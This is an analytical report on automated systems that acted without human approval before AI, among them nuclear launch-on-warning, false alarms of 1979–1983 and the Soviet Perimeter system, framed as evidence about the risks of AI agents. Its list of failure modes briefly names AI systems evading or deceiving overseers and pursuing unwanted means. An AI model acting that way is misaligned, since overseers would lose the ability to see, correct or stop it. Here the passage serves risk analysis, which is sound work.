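# Automated systems without a human in the loop before AI, and what their autonomy did to risk

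## What does it mean to take the human out of the loop?

An automated system without a human in the loop is a machine, or a strict procedure built around one, that acts on rules its designers set in advance, with no person deciding each case. Such systems are much older than artificial intelligence. By the end of the twentieth century they shut down chemical plants and traded shares, and they had come close to the decision to fire nuclear weapons.

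Much of the current worry about AI agents (AI programs that take actions to carry out tasks) is about their autonomy, meaning that they act before anyone has approved what they do. The older automated systems also acted without prior approval, but they had no goals and did not learn. Their record is therefore evidence about how much of the danger comes from autonomy alone.

### The loop and its levels

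The word "loop" comes from control engineering, where a controller measures the result of one action and uses it to correct the next. In 1965 M. J. Pedelty, reviewing artificial intelligence for NASA, divided control systems into those with a person inside the loop and those without, as the US Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) recounts in *The End of the Loop*. Writers on weapons later expanded the two categories to three. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which argues for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, separates robots that use force only on a human command, robots that a human operator oversees and can override, and robots that need no human input.

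The same distinction works outside warfare. A person is in the loop if the system cannot act until that person approves each action. A person is on the loop if the system acts by itself while the person watches and can stop it. The person is out of the loop if the system acts by itself and nobody can approve or stop the action in the time available, even if someone is assigned to supervise it. Human Rights Watch likewise counts a weapon as fully autonomous when its supervision is so limited that the operator is effectively absent.

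A pressure relief valve meets the third definition. A spring holds a disc against an opening in a boiler or tank with a force *F* that a fitter has set beforehand. The fluid pushes the disc outward with a force *pA*, its pressure times the area of the opening. The valve stays shut while *pA* is smaller than *F*. When the pressure exceeds *F/A*, the disc lifts, fluid escapes, the pressure drops and the spring closes the valve again. Nobody approves the release, and if the pressure rose quickly, nobody could do so in time. The US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard *Automation* (2003) defines automation as a device independently performing a function that a human used to perform. The valve fits this definition too, since an attendant with a gauge and a tap could do the same job, though less reliably. Few people would call the valve dangerous because of its autonomy, and most would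 consider a boiler more dangerous without one.

Official definitions draw the lines in slightly different places. Under the US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This covers weapons with a supervisor who can break off an attack as well as weapons with none. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or the specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The directive therefore mainly separates weapons with a human in the loop from all others. Heather Roff, a researcher whom the Future of Life Institute interviewed about the Pentagon's definition, asked whether "select" means anything more than "detect". The question is relevant to old devices such as land mines, which detect a weight and explode with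 no operator involved, but the directive excludes mines from its scope. The 2023 wording may change, because a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

Engineers have also used finer scales. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied vehicles and mechanical arms that work on the sea floor while a person controls them remotely. Their scale of ten levels of automation became the standard reference. The table condenses the scale and adds a last column that relates it to the loop.

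| Level | What the computer does | Place of the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the person does the whole task | No automation |
| 2–4 | Offers all the options, a short list, or one suggestion | In the loop |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | In the loop |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | On the loop |
| 7–9 | Acts first, then reports always (7), on request (8), or when its program calls for it (9) | On the loop if a stop is still possible, otherwise out |
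| 10 | Acts without regard to the person | Out of the loop |

A single number for the level of automation describes a large system only crudely, so *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into four stages (acquiring information, analyzing it, deciding, and acting) and lets each have its own level. A warning system can automate the first two stages almost completely and leave the decision to a person, who is formally in charge but relies on the information and analysis the system provides.

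### Present without deciding

DiNapoli wants the Department of Defense to stop using the term "loop" altogether, partly because whether a human is in the loop depends on where the loop is drawn. A driver using adaptive cruise control, which brakes and accelerates to keep a distance from the car ahead, is in the loop if the loop includes switching the system on, but on the loop if it includes only managing speed. One author he cites goes further and argues that a human is always in the loop because a human wrote the code. These objections are fair when the term is used loosely, but most of the difficulty goes away once one specifies the action. When the system applies the brakes at a particular moment, the driver is on the loop, and the programmer has already made all of his or her choices.

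His other complaint, which is harder to answer, is that the definition of being "in the loop" sets no standard for the quality of the person's involvement. Someone who presses a "fire" button whenever a light comes on is in the loop by definition, even though they decide nothing.

Lack of time is the plainest way that a human can be in the loop without having real control. The US Army's C-RAM system detects and tracks incoming rockets and mortar rounds, and shoots at them with hundreds of 20-millimeter rounds. An operator certifies the target but has very little time to do so, and a former operator whom DiNapoli quotes said that the task approaches the limit of what humans can react to. The operator has a button to approve the target, but it is doubtful whether anyone could reach a different conclusion in the time available.

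A person in the loop may also have the authority to act but too little information to act well. On August 21, 2017, the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker in the Singapore Strait, and ten sailors died. Control of the steering had passed by accident from one bridge station to another, and for some crucial minutes the crew, though still in the loop, did not know what the steering system was doing. The ship turned into the tanker's path while they were trying to regain control. The Navy first blamed the crew, but the National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the touch-screen steering system had made their errors more likely.

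Supervising an automated system can itself take a person out of the loop. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs in which operators have a great deal of responsibility and very little to do. Human factors specialists call an operator "out of the loop" when they are present and entitled to act but have lost track of the process because the machine normally runs it. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) discusses intermediate levels of automation as a remedy, reasoning that people who still do part of the work stay aware of the rest. A faster stop button helps an operator who has too little time to intervene, but not one who is out of the loop in this sense and does not know that anything is wrong.

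Procedure is the least visible of these causes. If the manual prescribes one response to each reading, and the organization punishes departures from the manual, the officer at the console works much like a relay. Such an officer can still be useful by slowing an automated process down. This role, called friction, is one of those that DiNapoli takes from the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price. The delay sometimes gives people time to reconsider.

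Five historical cases range from nominal human control to none. Launch on warning, the firing of nuclear missiles on sensor evidence of an attack before any warhead has landed, requires a leader's order but leaves only minutes to give it. By most accounts, a few duty officers kept a role in Perimeter, a Soviet system for sending out a retaliatory launch order after an attack had killed the leadership. At the American trading firm Knight Capital in 2012, staff could in principle stop the software that was sending out unintended orders, but they did not manage it in time. During the flash crash of 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, firms could switch off their own trading programs, but none could control how all the programs interacted. Safety-instrumented systems, the sensors, logic and valves that bring a dangerous industrial process to a stop, are designed to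 act without human approval. The ranking of the middle cases is debatable because a person's real influence depended on the moment and on who was watching.

### Autonomy, goals and learning

In this report, autonomy means only that a system acts without a person's decision in the particular case. Discussions of autonomous machines often conflate it with two other properties, goal-directedness and learning. A goal-directed system selects among possible actions, including ones nobody listed in advance, by how well they serve an outcome. A system that learns changes its response to a given input as a result of experience.

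A system can have autonomy, planning or learning without having all three. A chess program that recommends moves to a player plans by searching for whatever leads to a win, but it has no autonomy, because the player moves the piece. An email filter that updates itself from its user's corrections learns and acts without approval, but it does not plan. A relief valve has autonomy but neither plans nor learns.

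Official definitions have not always reflected this difference. In 2011 the UK Ministry of Defence included a goal-like capacity in its definition of autonomy, reserving "autonomous" for systems capable of understanding "higher level intent and direction". *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* criticizes this definition for demanding something close to general artificial intelligence. A missile battery that fires on its own is autonomous under the American definition but not under the British one.

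A machine following simple rules can look purposeful. Engineers at MIT in the late 1970s described a short program with which a remote manipulator could take a nut off a bolt. The arm grips the nut, gives it half a turn and pulls. If the resistance is above a set force, the arm lets go, returns and turns again; if not, the nut is free and the program ends. The purpose of removing the nut was the programmer's, though an onlooker might say that the arm is trying to get it off. The program has no step for dealing with a seized nut, so the arm would go on turning until somebody pressed the stop button.

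The manipulator, like the valve, is a fixed-rule system. Its designers set its response to each input in advance, and experience does not change it. Most current AI systems also do not change with experience once in use, but their responses come from training, and no designer chose them one by one. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* calls these systems static because they learn from a fixed body of data before use, while "continual learning" systems keep updating afterwards. Developers can test a static system against known scenarios and expect it to stay the same, but a certificate for a system that keeps changing may lose its value in the field.

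Fixed-rule systems therefore let researchers study autonomy almost in isolation. These systems have no goals of their own and don't learn, so any harm they do must come from their rules, their speed, their surroundings or the people involved. The isolation is incomplete because the machines' owners, operators and rivals had goals, learned from experience and changed the machines accordingly. A collection of simple rules can also grow too large for anyone to foresee what it will do.

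### Stopping safely, and the opposite

How dangerous autonomy is depends a good deal on what happens when the system stops. A safe state is a condition in which a system can stop without causing the harm it guards against, such as a closed valve or a halted market. In an elevator, springs clamp the brake shut and an electromagnet holds it open only while current flows, so a power cut stops the car. Passengers may be stuck between floors, but they do not fall. The designers could let the brake act without anyone's approval because a mistaken stop does little harm. An aircraft in flight has no safe state, because switching everything off would cause an accident.

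A fail-deadly system, by contrast, is designed so that losing its controllers leads to an attack instead of a halt. The reasoning comes from nuclear deterrence. If a country's missiles are useless once its leaders are dead, an enemy may be tempted to strike the leaders first. Retaliation that doesn't depend on their survival removes that temptation. Such a system doesn't have to be automated. British missile submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister for use if an attack destroys the government, and a letter that ordered retaliation would make the arrangement fail-deadly even though people carry out every step.

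For conventional weapons, the Department of Defense took the opposite course. The 2012 version of its directive barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform from selecting new targets by itself if the platform lost communications. A Ukrainian developer has described a case closer to the fail-deadly pattern, in which ten drones had no link to their operators and relied on onboard AI to identify and attack targets. Homeland Security News Wire relayed his account from a June 2026 report.

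Weapons have no perfectly safe state, because holding fire also carries risk. The Department of Defense says explicitly in its 2023 directive that minimizing failures does not mean reducing risk to the lowest possible level by never engaging a target. Launch on warning and Perimeter both raise this problem, unlike a relief valve.

### Eight failures to look for

Eight kinds of failure that people now associate with the autonomy of AI agents can be looked for in the older systems:

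1. Outrunning correction: the system does its damage faster than a person can notice the error and reverse it.
2. Specification failure: the system does what its designers told it to do, and their instructions left out something they cared about.
3. Cascades between systems: the output of one automated system triggers another, whose response triggers further systems or the first one again.
4. Acting in conditions never tested: the system meets a situation that its designers did not foresee or try out, and acts anyway.
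5. Failure to shut down in time: people know that something is wrong and want to stop the system, but cannot find or work the means before the harm is done.
6. Competitive pressure to remove people: an organization that would prefer to keep a person in the loop gives this up because its rivals are faster or cheaper without one.
7. Choosing means nobody asked for: the system pursues an assigned outcome by a route that its designers neither listed nor wanted.
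8. Evading or deceiving overseers: the system acts so that the people responsible for it cannot see, correct or stop what it is doing.

The sixth is a failure of organizations more than of machines, and it can happen without advanced technology. After the *McCain* collision, a Navy investigation acknowledged that designers tend to add automation for economic reasons, such as reducing crew size, without considering how it affects the operators.

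Choosing unwanted means and evading overseers seem to require goal-directedness by definition. A relief valve cannot look for another way to lower the pressure, and it has no reason to hide a leak. If a fixed-rule system appeared to do either, the more likely explanation would be an imprecise description of its behavior. The other six definitions don't mention a goal or the capacity to learn, so how much harm those six can do alone remains an open question.

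## How close did launch on warning come to an automatic decision?

A nuclear missile fired from Russia takes about thirty minutes to reach the United States. A country that wants to launch on warning must use that time to detect the attack, confirm it, reach its leader, get a decision and send the order to the missile crews. The leader is formally in the loop, but whether he or she really decides anything depends on how many minutes remain and how far the sensors, computers and duty officers' checklists have already determined the decision.

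### Missiles that cannot move

Bombers can take off on a warning and wait in the air for orders, and submarines at sea are hard to find. But missiles in silos must either survive an attack or be launched before it arrives. As Soviet warheads became more numerous and accurate, American planners worried that the land-based missiles might be destroyed before anyone could launch them.

The idea of launching missiles before an incoming attack lands is older than the sensors required to do it. In June 1959 the MIT professor Jerome Wiesner told President Eisenhower that an infrared warning system would make it possible to launch missiles after a warning. Planners at the National Security Council had doubts, according to a documentary history by the National Security Archive (2019), a nongovernmental group that publishes declassified records. Commanders could recall a bomber but not a ballistic missile,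 so the planners thought it essential to avoid launching on a false warning.

In the early 1960s the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, a radar network, began to provide about fifteen minutes of warning. Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara assured a senator that this was enough time to assess the warning, convene the president and his advisers, send an order, and launch the alert bombers and some of the missiles. But he seems to have disliked the idea of launching on warning. One witness recalled him telling an Air Force general that the United States would never do it while he and Kennedy were in office, even if that required 10,000 Minuteman missiles so that enough would survive an attack.

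Infrared satellites lengthened the warning to between 25 and 30 minutes in the 1970s, and by the end of the decade the Pentagon had written a prompt-launch option into the national war plan. In the fall of 1979, William Odom, an Army officer on the White House staff, argued for cancelling it. He thought the warning systems were not good enough to show that American missiles were under attack. He also pointed out that these missiles would hit silos the Soviet Union had just emptied, and that their explosions could destroy American warheads arriving in a later strike. Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, favored the option because it made an attack on the Minuteman fields riskier for the attacker, and his view prevailed.

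Officials have used "launch on warning" and "launch under attack" loosely, and during the Cold War the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave both the same definition. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh 1985), a Navy lieutenant's master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, makes a more useful distinction. Marsh defines launch on warning as a policy under which a report from one kind of sensor is enough to launch. Launch under attack requires reports from two kinds that rely on different physical effects, usually a satellite that detects the heat of the rocket's exhaust and a radar that tracks the object itself. This makes launch under attack slower but much less prone to false alarms.

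### Thirty minutes, and the president's share

Marsh also worked out a timeline for a Soviet attack with intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). In the table, NORAD is the joint US-Canadian command that ran the warning network from inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | A satellite detects heat and a first report flags a possible launch |
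| 2 | A fuller report gives the launch point and direction |
| 2.5 | Computers label the event a threat or no threat, and duty officers can begin to confer |
| 5.5 to 9.5 | A radar picks up the missiles |
| 6.5 at the earliest | After NORAD's commander has given an assessment and senior officers have conferred, the president has joined the call |
| 24 to 27 | Last moment for an order that would get the American missiles out in time |
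| 30 | The warheads land |

On this schedule the president has between 13.5 and 20.5 minutes to decide. The nonproliferation scholar Jeffrey Lewis estimates two to three minutes at best in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, a timeline for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). By his account, confirming that the attack is real and launching the missiles take up most of the half hour.

The two estimates are far apart, and the lower one is probably closer to what a president should expect. Marsh gets the higher figures by assuming that each conference takes about a minute and that communications work throughout. In the false alarm of June 3, 1980, officers needed 24 minutes to get from the first display to the second conference. They had no real missiles to track, which slowed them down, but a minute per conference still looks optimistic.

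Submarines make the problem worse because a missile launched from near the coast arrives in roughly nine to twelve minutes. Marsh estimates that the president would have two and a half minutes to decide if the radar confirms the launch quickly, and none if it does not. American procedure lets the president order a launch alone, and Lewis notes that nobody can countermand the order afterwards if the alarm turns out to be false.

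### The test that looked like an attack

Warnings that needed checking were common. According to figures Marsh obtained from the Air Force, from 1977 to 1983 NORAD's staff held between 43 and 255 conferences a year on possible threats, in addition to thousands of routine ones. Six cases reached the second stage, a threat assessment conference, which brought in more senior officers, and none reached the third, which would have included the president.

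On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD showed a large Soviet missile attack. The same picture appeared at the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and the land-based missiles, and at the Pentagon's command center. Software that simulated an attack was running as a test on NORAD's computers, and its output somehow crossed into the live warning display. Press reports that somebody had loaded a training tape by mistake were a distortion, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). NORAD's commander later conceded that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but had not received the money.

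Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off. The command post was a converted Boeing 747 from which the president would direct a nuclear war, but neither he nor the secretary of defense was on board. Officers rejected the alarm because the sensors themselves had detected no launches. NORAD's staff later told Senator Gary Hart that almost from the start they had thought the warning was very probably false.

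Robert Gates, a former White House staff member who later became secretary of defense, tells a more alarming story in his memoirs. Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, at three in the morning and told him that some 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from phoning President Carter when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dates this to November 9, 1979, and Gates's mention of exercise tapes fits that date. But other accounts put the November alarm at about 10:50 a.m. Washington time, while the alarm of June 3, 1980 began at about 2:25 a.m., much closer to the hour Gates gives. Gates was repeating what Brzezinski had told him, and either man may have merged the two events, so the story is weak evidence for how near any particular alarm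 came to the president.

### A faulty chip and a long checklist

A failing 46-cent chip in a communications computer caused the alarms of June 1980. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command centers to check that its lines to them were open. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s.

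Declassified chronologies of the night of June 3 agree to within about a minute. At 2:25 a.m. the display at SAC showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes SAC's duty controller had ordered the alert crews to board their bombers and tankers and start the engines. NORAD reported that no sensor had detected anything, SAC's screen cleared, and the crews shut the engines down but stayed on board. Then SAC's display showed 2,020 ICBMs. At 2:37 the Pentagon's screen, which had been quiet, showed 200 submarine-launched missiles, and shortly afterwards 220 ICBMs that had supposedly already landed.

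By then, according to a Senate report by Hart and Barry Goldwater, every command post believed the data were wrong. The duty officer at the Pentagon nevertheless convened the first-stage conference at 2:39 and raised it to a threat assessment conference at 2:49. The senators described this as a way to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But such a conference also sets off preparations. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off at 2:51 and stayed up for several hours. The president's aircraft taxied into position at Andrews Air Force Base and stopped there. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false number appeared.

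NORAD then returned its computers to the same configuration to try to reproduce the fault, and on June 6 the false numbers appeared again. NORAD said within four minutes that there was no attack, but the SAC crews had already run to their aircraft and started the engines again. SAC took 17 minutes to end its alert.

There was strong evidence against these alarms from the start. SAC and the Pentagon received raw data on submarine launches directly from satellites and some of the radars, alongside NORAD's summary, and the raw data showed nothing. The numbers also changed abruptly and differed between command centers. Officers noticed this but still took the steps required for the warning on the display. Brown told Carter that "human safeguards" would always prevent anything irretrievable, and in June 1980 they did. But the same people also started bomber engines twice in four days because of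 a broken chip, and the second time they already knew that the system was producing errors.

### Five missiles over Serpukhov

The Soviet alarm of September 26, 1983 is less well documented, and much of the record comes from interviews that the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, gave years later. He was in charge that night at the command center south of Moscow that ran the early-warning satellites. Shortly after midnight, the system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. A siren sounded, and the computer rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov had to judge the warning and report to his superiors, but he could not have launched any missiles himself.

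He reported a false alarm. By his own account, he reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also distrusted the satellite system, which was new, and operators watching its images directly saw no rocket plume. Soviet ground radars showed nothing either, but they could not detect a missile until it rose above the horizon, so for some minutes he could infer little from this. He later said he had not been sure. The usual explanation for the alarm is that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had lined up with the satellite's view of an American missile field.

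How much depended on Petrov is open to dispute. His superiors would have had other sources to consult, and Soviet launch procedure normally required radar confirmation too. In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) treat the case as roughly equal to an American threat assessment conference that went no further. They place only one known alarm a level higher, at the stage that involves the national leader. It occurred in 1995, when a Norwegian research rocket appeared on Russian radar as a possible submarine-launched missile.

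Petrov's rule that a real attack would involve many missiles would not have exposed every false alarm. It would have cast doubt on the two missiles that SAC's screen showed in June 1980, but not on the 200 that followed. It would also have failed in November 1979, when the display showed a large attack because a programmer had written a test to resemble one. Only a check of the sensors themselves could expose all three errors.

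None of these systems could fire a missile by itself. Marsh points out that in the United States one computer system gathered the warning data and a separate one controlled the launch procedure, with people between them at every step. Preparations for war, which involved aircraft engines and airborne command posts, were nearly automatic, but officers followed a checklist and each step was reversible. The mathematician Bernard Bereanu had modeled the danger as a closed circuit in which a false American warning triggers an American launch, the Soviet warning system detects that launch, and a Soviet launch follows. Marsh's objection that an American warning could not trigger a launch without people is sound for 1980. It is less reassuring about a milder cascade, in which Soviet officers see American bombers preparing to take off and put their own forces on alert. When reporters asked the Pentagon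 about that in 1980, an official replied that he hoped the Soviet Union had safeguards as good as America's.

### What an alarm is worth

The officers had one more reason for doubt, which was that nobody expected an attack that day. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much this matters. Let *p* be the probability of an attack on a given day before any alarm, *d* the probability that the system detects a real attack, and *f* the probability of a false alarm on a day without one. The probability that an alarm is real is then

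*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

The numbers below are illustrative and do not describe any actual warning system. Suppose *d* is 95% and *f* is 1 in 1,000. On a quiet day, when *p* is 1 in a million, an alarm has about a 0.1% chance of indicating a real attack. In a crisis that raises *p* to 1 in 1,000, the same alarm has about a 49% chance of indicating one.

Suppose a second sensor has the same error rates as the first, and its errors are independent of the first's. If both report an attack during the crisis, the probability that it is real rises from 49% to 99.9%. If the second reports nothing when it should have detected an attack, the probability falls to under 5%. Waiting for the radar is therefore very valuable, but it takes three to seven minutes that the president may not have.

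NORAD's rule for crises seems to have weakened this protection. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who became the best-known critic of the posture, described the rule in a passage that Barrett and colleagues quote. NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and intelligence about the adversary's intentions, and positive indications from any two justified a "high confidence" assessment. In a severe crisis the intelligence would already be positive, so a single faulty sensor could supply the second indication. On the illustrative numbers, a warning reported to the president with "high confidence" would then be as likely to be false as true. Blair added that in a crisis NORAD would treat the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack, so a broken radar would count as evidence of an attack that a working radar might have ruled out.

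As far as the public record shows, this is the closest the American system came to an automatic decision. A formula set in advance could have turned one machine's error into an official finding that the country was under attack, leaving the president a few minutes to reject it. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 never tested the formula because, although relations with Moscow were poor, neither side expected war within days.

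### Two attempts to put a number on it

Marsh estimated how long it would take for false alarms to cause a war. She counted the six threat assessment conferences as false alarms over six years, or one a year. (Her table covers seven years, which would make the rate slightly lower.) Under launch on warning, where one kind of sensor is enough, the expected wait for an alarm that could start a war is at least one year. The wait would be longer to the extent that alarms end quickly or presidents hesitate.

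Under a launch-under-attack policy, a mistaken launch requires two false alarms from different sensors to overlap for at least three minutes, the shortest time in which the United States could carry out a launch order. For ICBMs, the second alarm must therefore begin within 27 minutes of the first. If alarms arrive at random, averaging one a year, the chance of that is 27 divided by the number of minutes in a year, or about 0.000051. The expected wait for such an overlap is the inverse, about 19,467 years.

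That second figure holds only if the alarms are independent, and both American cases cast doubt on that. The faulty chip was downstream of all the sensors, in the equipment that sent NORAD's summary to the other command centers, and in one night it produced false reports of both submarine-launched missiles and ICBMs. The test software of 1979 simulated a whole attack. Each was a common-cause failure, a single fault that can defeat several supposedly separate safeguards at once. Staff can still catch such a fault by telephoning the sensor sites, as they did, but multiplying two small probabilities doesn't measure that protection. Marsh's thesis supports the modest conclusion that requiring a second kind of sensor lowers the risk considerably, but not the estimate of a 19,000-year wait.

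Barrett and colleagues built a more elaborate model, a fault tree, which is a diagram engineers use to trace how smaller failures combine to produce a large one. At the top of the tree is an inadvertent war, which requires a false alarm, its escalation to the president, and a decision to launch. Each of these has separate branches for calm periods and crises. Every input has a range instead of a single value. The yearly chance of a US-Russian crisis runs from zero to 6%, with 2% the most likely, and a crisis lasts 13 to 30 days, as the Cuban Missile Crisis did, depending on how one counts. Barrett and colleagues then ran the model 10,000 times with values drawn from these ranges.

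The estimated probability of inadvertent nuclear war averaged 2% a year, with a median of 0.9%, and 90% of the results fell between 0.02% and 7%. The average fell to 1% and the median to 0.3% under the assumption that no leader would believe an alarm in calm times.

The range is that wide mostly because so little is known. The false-alarm rates are American figures from 1977 to 1983, because NORAD has not released newer ones, and the model applies them to Russia as well. There is almost no data on the probability that a leader would order a launch. For an event that has never happened, the model initially treats every probability as equally likely, then updates on the cases observed. With one case and no launch, this method gives an average probability of one in three, which reflects the lack of cases more than how leaders behave. The method also has an odd effect on the earlier step in the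 tree. If false alarms are rarer than assumed, the model has fewer harmless ones to update on, so it gives each remaining alarm a higher probability of reaching the president.

Barrett and colleagues acknowledge most of this and advise readers to give more weight to ranges and trends than to specific values. The trends are more useful. If both countries moved their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, and each could be confident the other had done so, the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year. The improvement comes from having more time to decide, since the rate of false alarms in the model stays the same.

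### The case for keeping the option

In 2018 Congress asked for a study of ways to give the president more time to decide. The resulting study, *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden et al., 2019), from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research center, carefully defends the existing arrangement. It argues that an adversary who knew American missiles would stay in their silos could plan to destroy them and then demand surrender. That plan is much less attractive if the missiles might be gone when the warheads land. The option to launch on warning therefore deters even if no president ever uses it.

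The paper also rates the danger of a mistaken launch as extremely low. Staff identified every past false warning before it reached the president for a decision, and the Pentagon has added safeguards since. Even a president who believed a mistaken warning would have little reason to fire at once, because submarines at sea would survive and could retaliate later. Only a massive attack that seemed likely to succeed would create real pressure to launch immediately. A president could also make the opposite error of waiting too long and losing forces that could have limited the damage. Marsh had made a similar point in statistical terms, arguing that a policy that reduces the chance of one error raises the chance of the other.

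These arguments have some force, particularly the one about submarines, but that one also weakens the case for the option to launch on warning. If the submarines already guarantee retaliation, being able to fire the silo missiles early adds little deterrence, and that small gain has to be weighed against the chance of an irreversible mistake.

The safety record is also short. Six correct rejections in six threat assessment conferences are encouraging, but by the statistical test that Barrett and colleagues use to check their own results, that record is compatible at the 95% level with a failure rate as high as 39% per alarm. The true rate is surely far lower, but confidence in that rests on the sensors and procedures, not on the record. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose argument the National Security Archive summarizes, adds that the same alarms might have turned out worse during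 a Soviet missile test or at a time of serious tension. People also do not reliably overrule machines, and in experiments they have followed automated advice that was wrong.

Some analysts favor a middle course that they call "decide under attack". The president would use the warning time to consult and perhaps to choose a response, but the forces would carry it out only after nuclear explosions had confirmed the attack. A false alarm would therefore not lead to a launch, since no warhead would land. In a real attack, however, many silo missiles would be lost, and communications would have to keep working under bombardment. Chambers and colleagues advise against giving up the option to launch promptly, but several of their recommendations, such as command links and forces that can survive a first strike, would make waiting easier. The Soviet system Perimeter addressed the same problem in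 a different way, since leaders who know that retaliation will follow their deaths have less reason to hurry.

### Postures in 2025 and 2026

The United States kept its Minuteman missiles on alert and kept the option to launch on warning. Its stated policy has changed little since Ronald Reagan's 1981 directive, which said the country would not rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner" but would leave Soviet planners uncertain, as the National Security Archive reports. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review says the country can launch during an attack but does not depend on doing so. It also commits the United States to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to a presidential decision on nuclear use, though an order given two minutes after a warning would meet that commitment.

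Russia appears to rely more heavily on launch on warning. Its silos hold a large share of its warheads, and Blair argued that the option became central to Soviet and then Russian planning as the warning systems improved. In October 2018, Vladimir Putin described a policy of counterattack on warning. The nuclear doctrine he approved in November 2024 lists reliable data about a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies as one of the conditions for possible nuclear use.

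China long kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles and planned to retaliate only after absorbing an attack. It still promises never to use nuclear weapons first, which is compatible with firing on warning if the warning is correct. In its December 2025 report to Congress on the Chinese military, the US Defense Department described progress toward an "early warning counterstrike" capability, supported by infrared satellites, large radars and more than a hundred missiles in new silos. Like the American silos, these can't be moved, and Chinese leaders who wanted to save the missiles in them would also have about half an hour to launch them.

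## What did the Soviet Perimeter system automate, and did it raise the risk of war?

Perimeter, the Soviet system for sending a launch order after the leadership's death, was in service by the mid-1980s, and Russian generals say it still works. Western writers usually call it Dead Hand, although some Russian accounts use that name only for one disputed part, a set of sensors that could start the launch without a human decision.

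Perimeter may have made launch on warning less dangerous by giving leaders a reason to wait, but it also created a new way for a war to start by mistake. Which effect was larger depends partly on how automatic the system was, and the people who built and ran it disagree about that.

### The fear of decapitation

Soviet planners feared that a surprise attack would destroy the leadership in Moscow before anyone there could order a reply. Strategists call such an attack decapitation. Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995), in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a study for the Pentagon, collected the recollections of retired Soviet officials on this and much else. In the accompanying volume of testimony, *Interviews and Discussions with Cold-War Era Planners and Analysts*, Vitalii Kataev, a Central Committee adviser on defense, recalls that his department regarded the early 1980s as a "pre-wartime period"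 and kept someone on duty every night. The American Pershing II missiles in Europe worried him especially. They could not reach most Soviet missiles, so he concluded that their only possible target was the leadership in Moscow. (The United States said that their range fell short of the city.)

American planners had the same fear. According to Bruce Blair (2014), declassified US studies all concluded that a small number of Soviet weapons could kill US political and military leaders and destroy their means of sending launch orders. Successive presidents therefore gave generals and admirals authority to launch under certain conditions, an arrangement known as predelegation. Soviet leaders refused to do so because, in Blair's view, it went against a political culture of control from the top. They instead dug deep command bunkers and, partly to avoid handing the decision to their own generals,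 built an apparatus to automate retaliation.

The physicist Ashton Carter (1985), later US secretary of defense, described two duties that nuclear commanders must reconcile. They must maintain negative control, which means that nobody fires without an order, and positive control, which means that the forces respond reliably to a genuine order. A decapitation strike, which kills the leadership, destroys positive control but leaves negative control in place, so crews with working missiles would wait for an order that nobody was alive to send. Perimeter was designed to supply that order, which makes it fail-deadly.

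### From the switch to the silos

Blair described the mechanism in detail soon after the Cold War. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, a newspaper article, relied on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, and US officials corroborated key details. Combined with later accounts, his description gives six steps:

1. Activation: in a crisis, the General Staff, the highest Soviet military body, sends a coded message to a radio bunker about 40 miles south of Moscow. The message contains part of the unlock codes that normally prevent lower ranks from launching missiles. With it, the bunker can operate without further instructions.
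2. Detection: sensors watch for nuclear explosions. Different witnesses list light, seismic shock, radioactivity and a jump in air pressure.
3. Communications check: other equipment registers whether the lines to the General Staff still work. If they do, someone who can give an order is presumably alive, and the system does not go ahead.
4. The order: if there have been explosions and the lines are dead, the bunker sends out a launch order, complete with unlock codes, through a buried low-frequency antenna. What its crew contributes at this point is the main subject of dispute.
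5. Command rockets: the order reaches special rockets as far as 600 miles away, which carry radio transmitters. They record it, launch, and broadcast it for about thirty minutes as they fly over the missile fields.
6. Launch: nuclear missiles in silos and on trucks receive the signal and fire.

The command rockets were built because nuclear explosions wreck cables and antennas on the ground, while a transmitter high above the country can reach distant missile fields directly. Varfolomei Korobushin, who had been responsible for the control systems of the Strategic Rocket Forces, said the rockets stood in silos able to withstand about 3,400 pounds per square inch of blast pressure, compared with upwards of 1,400 for ordinary missile silos.

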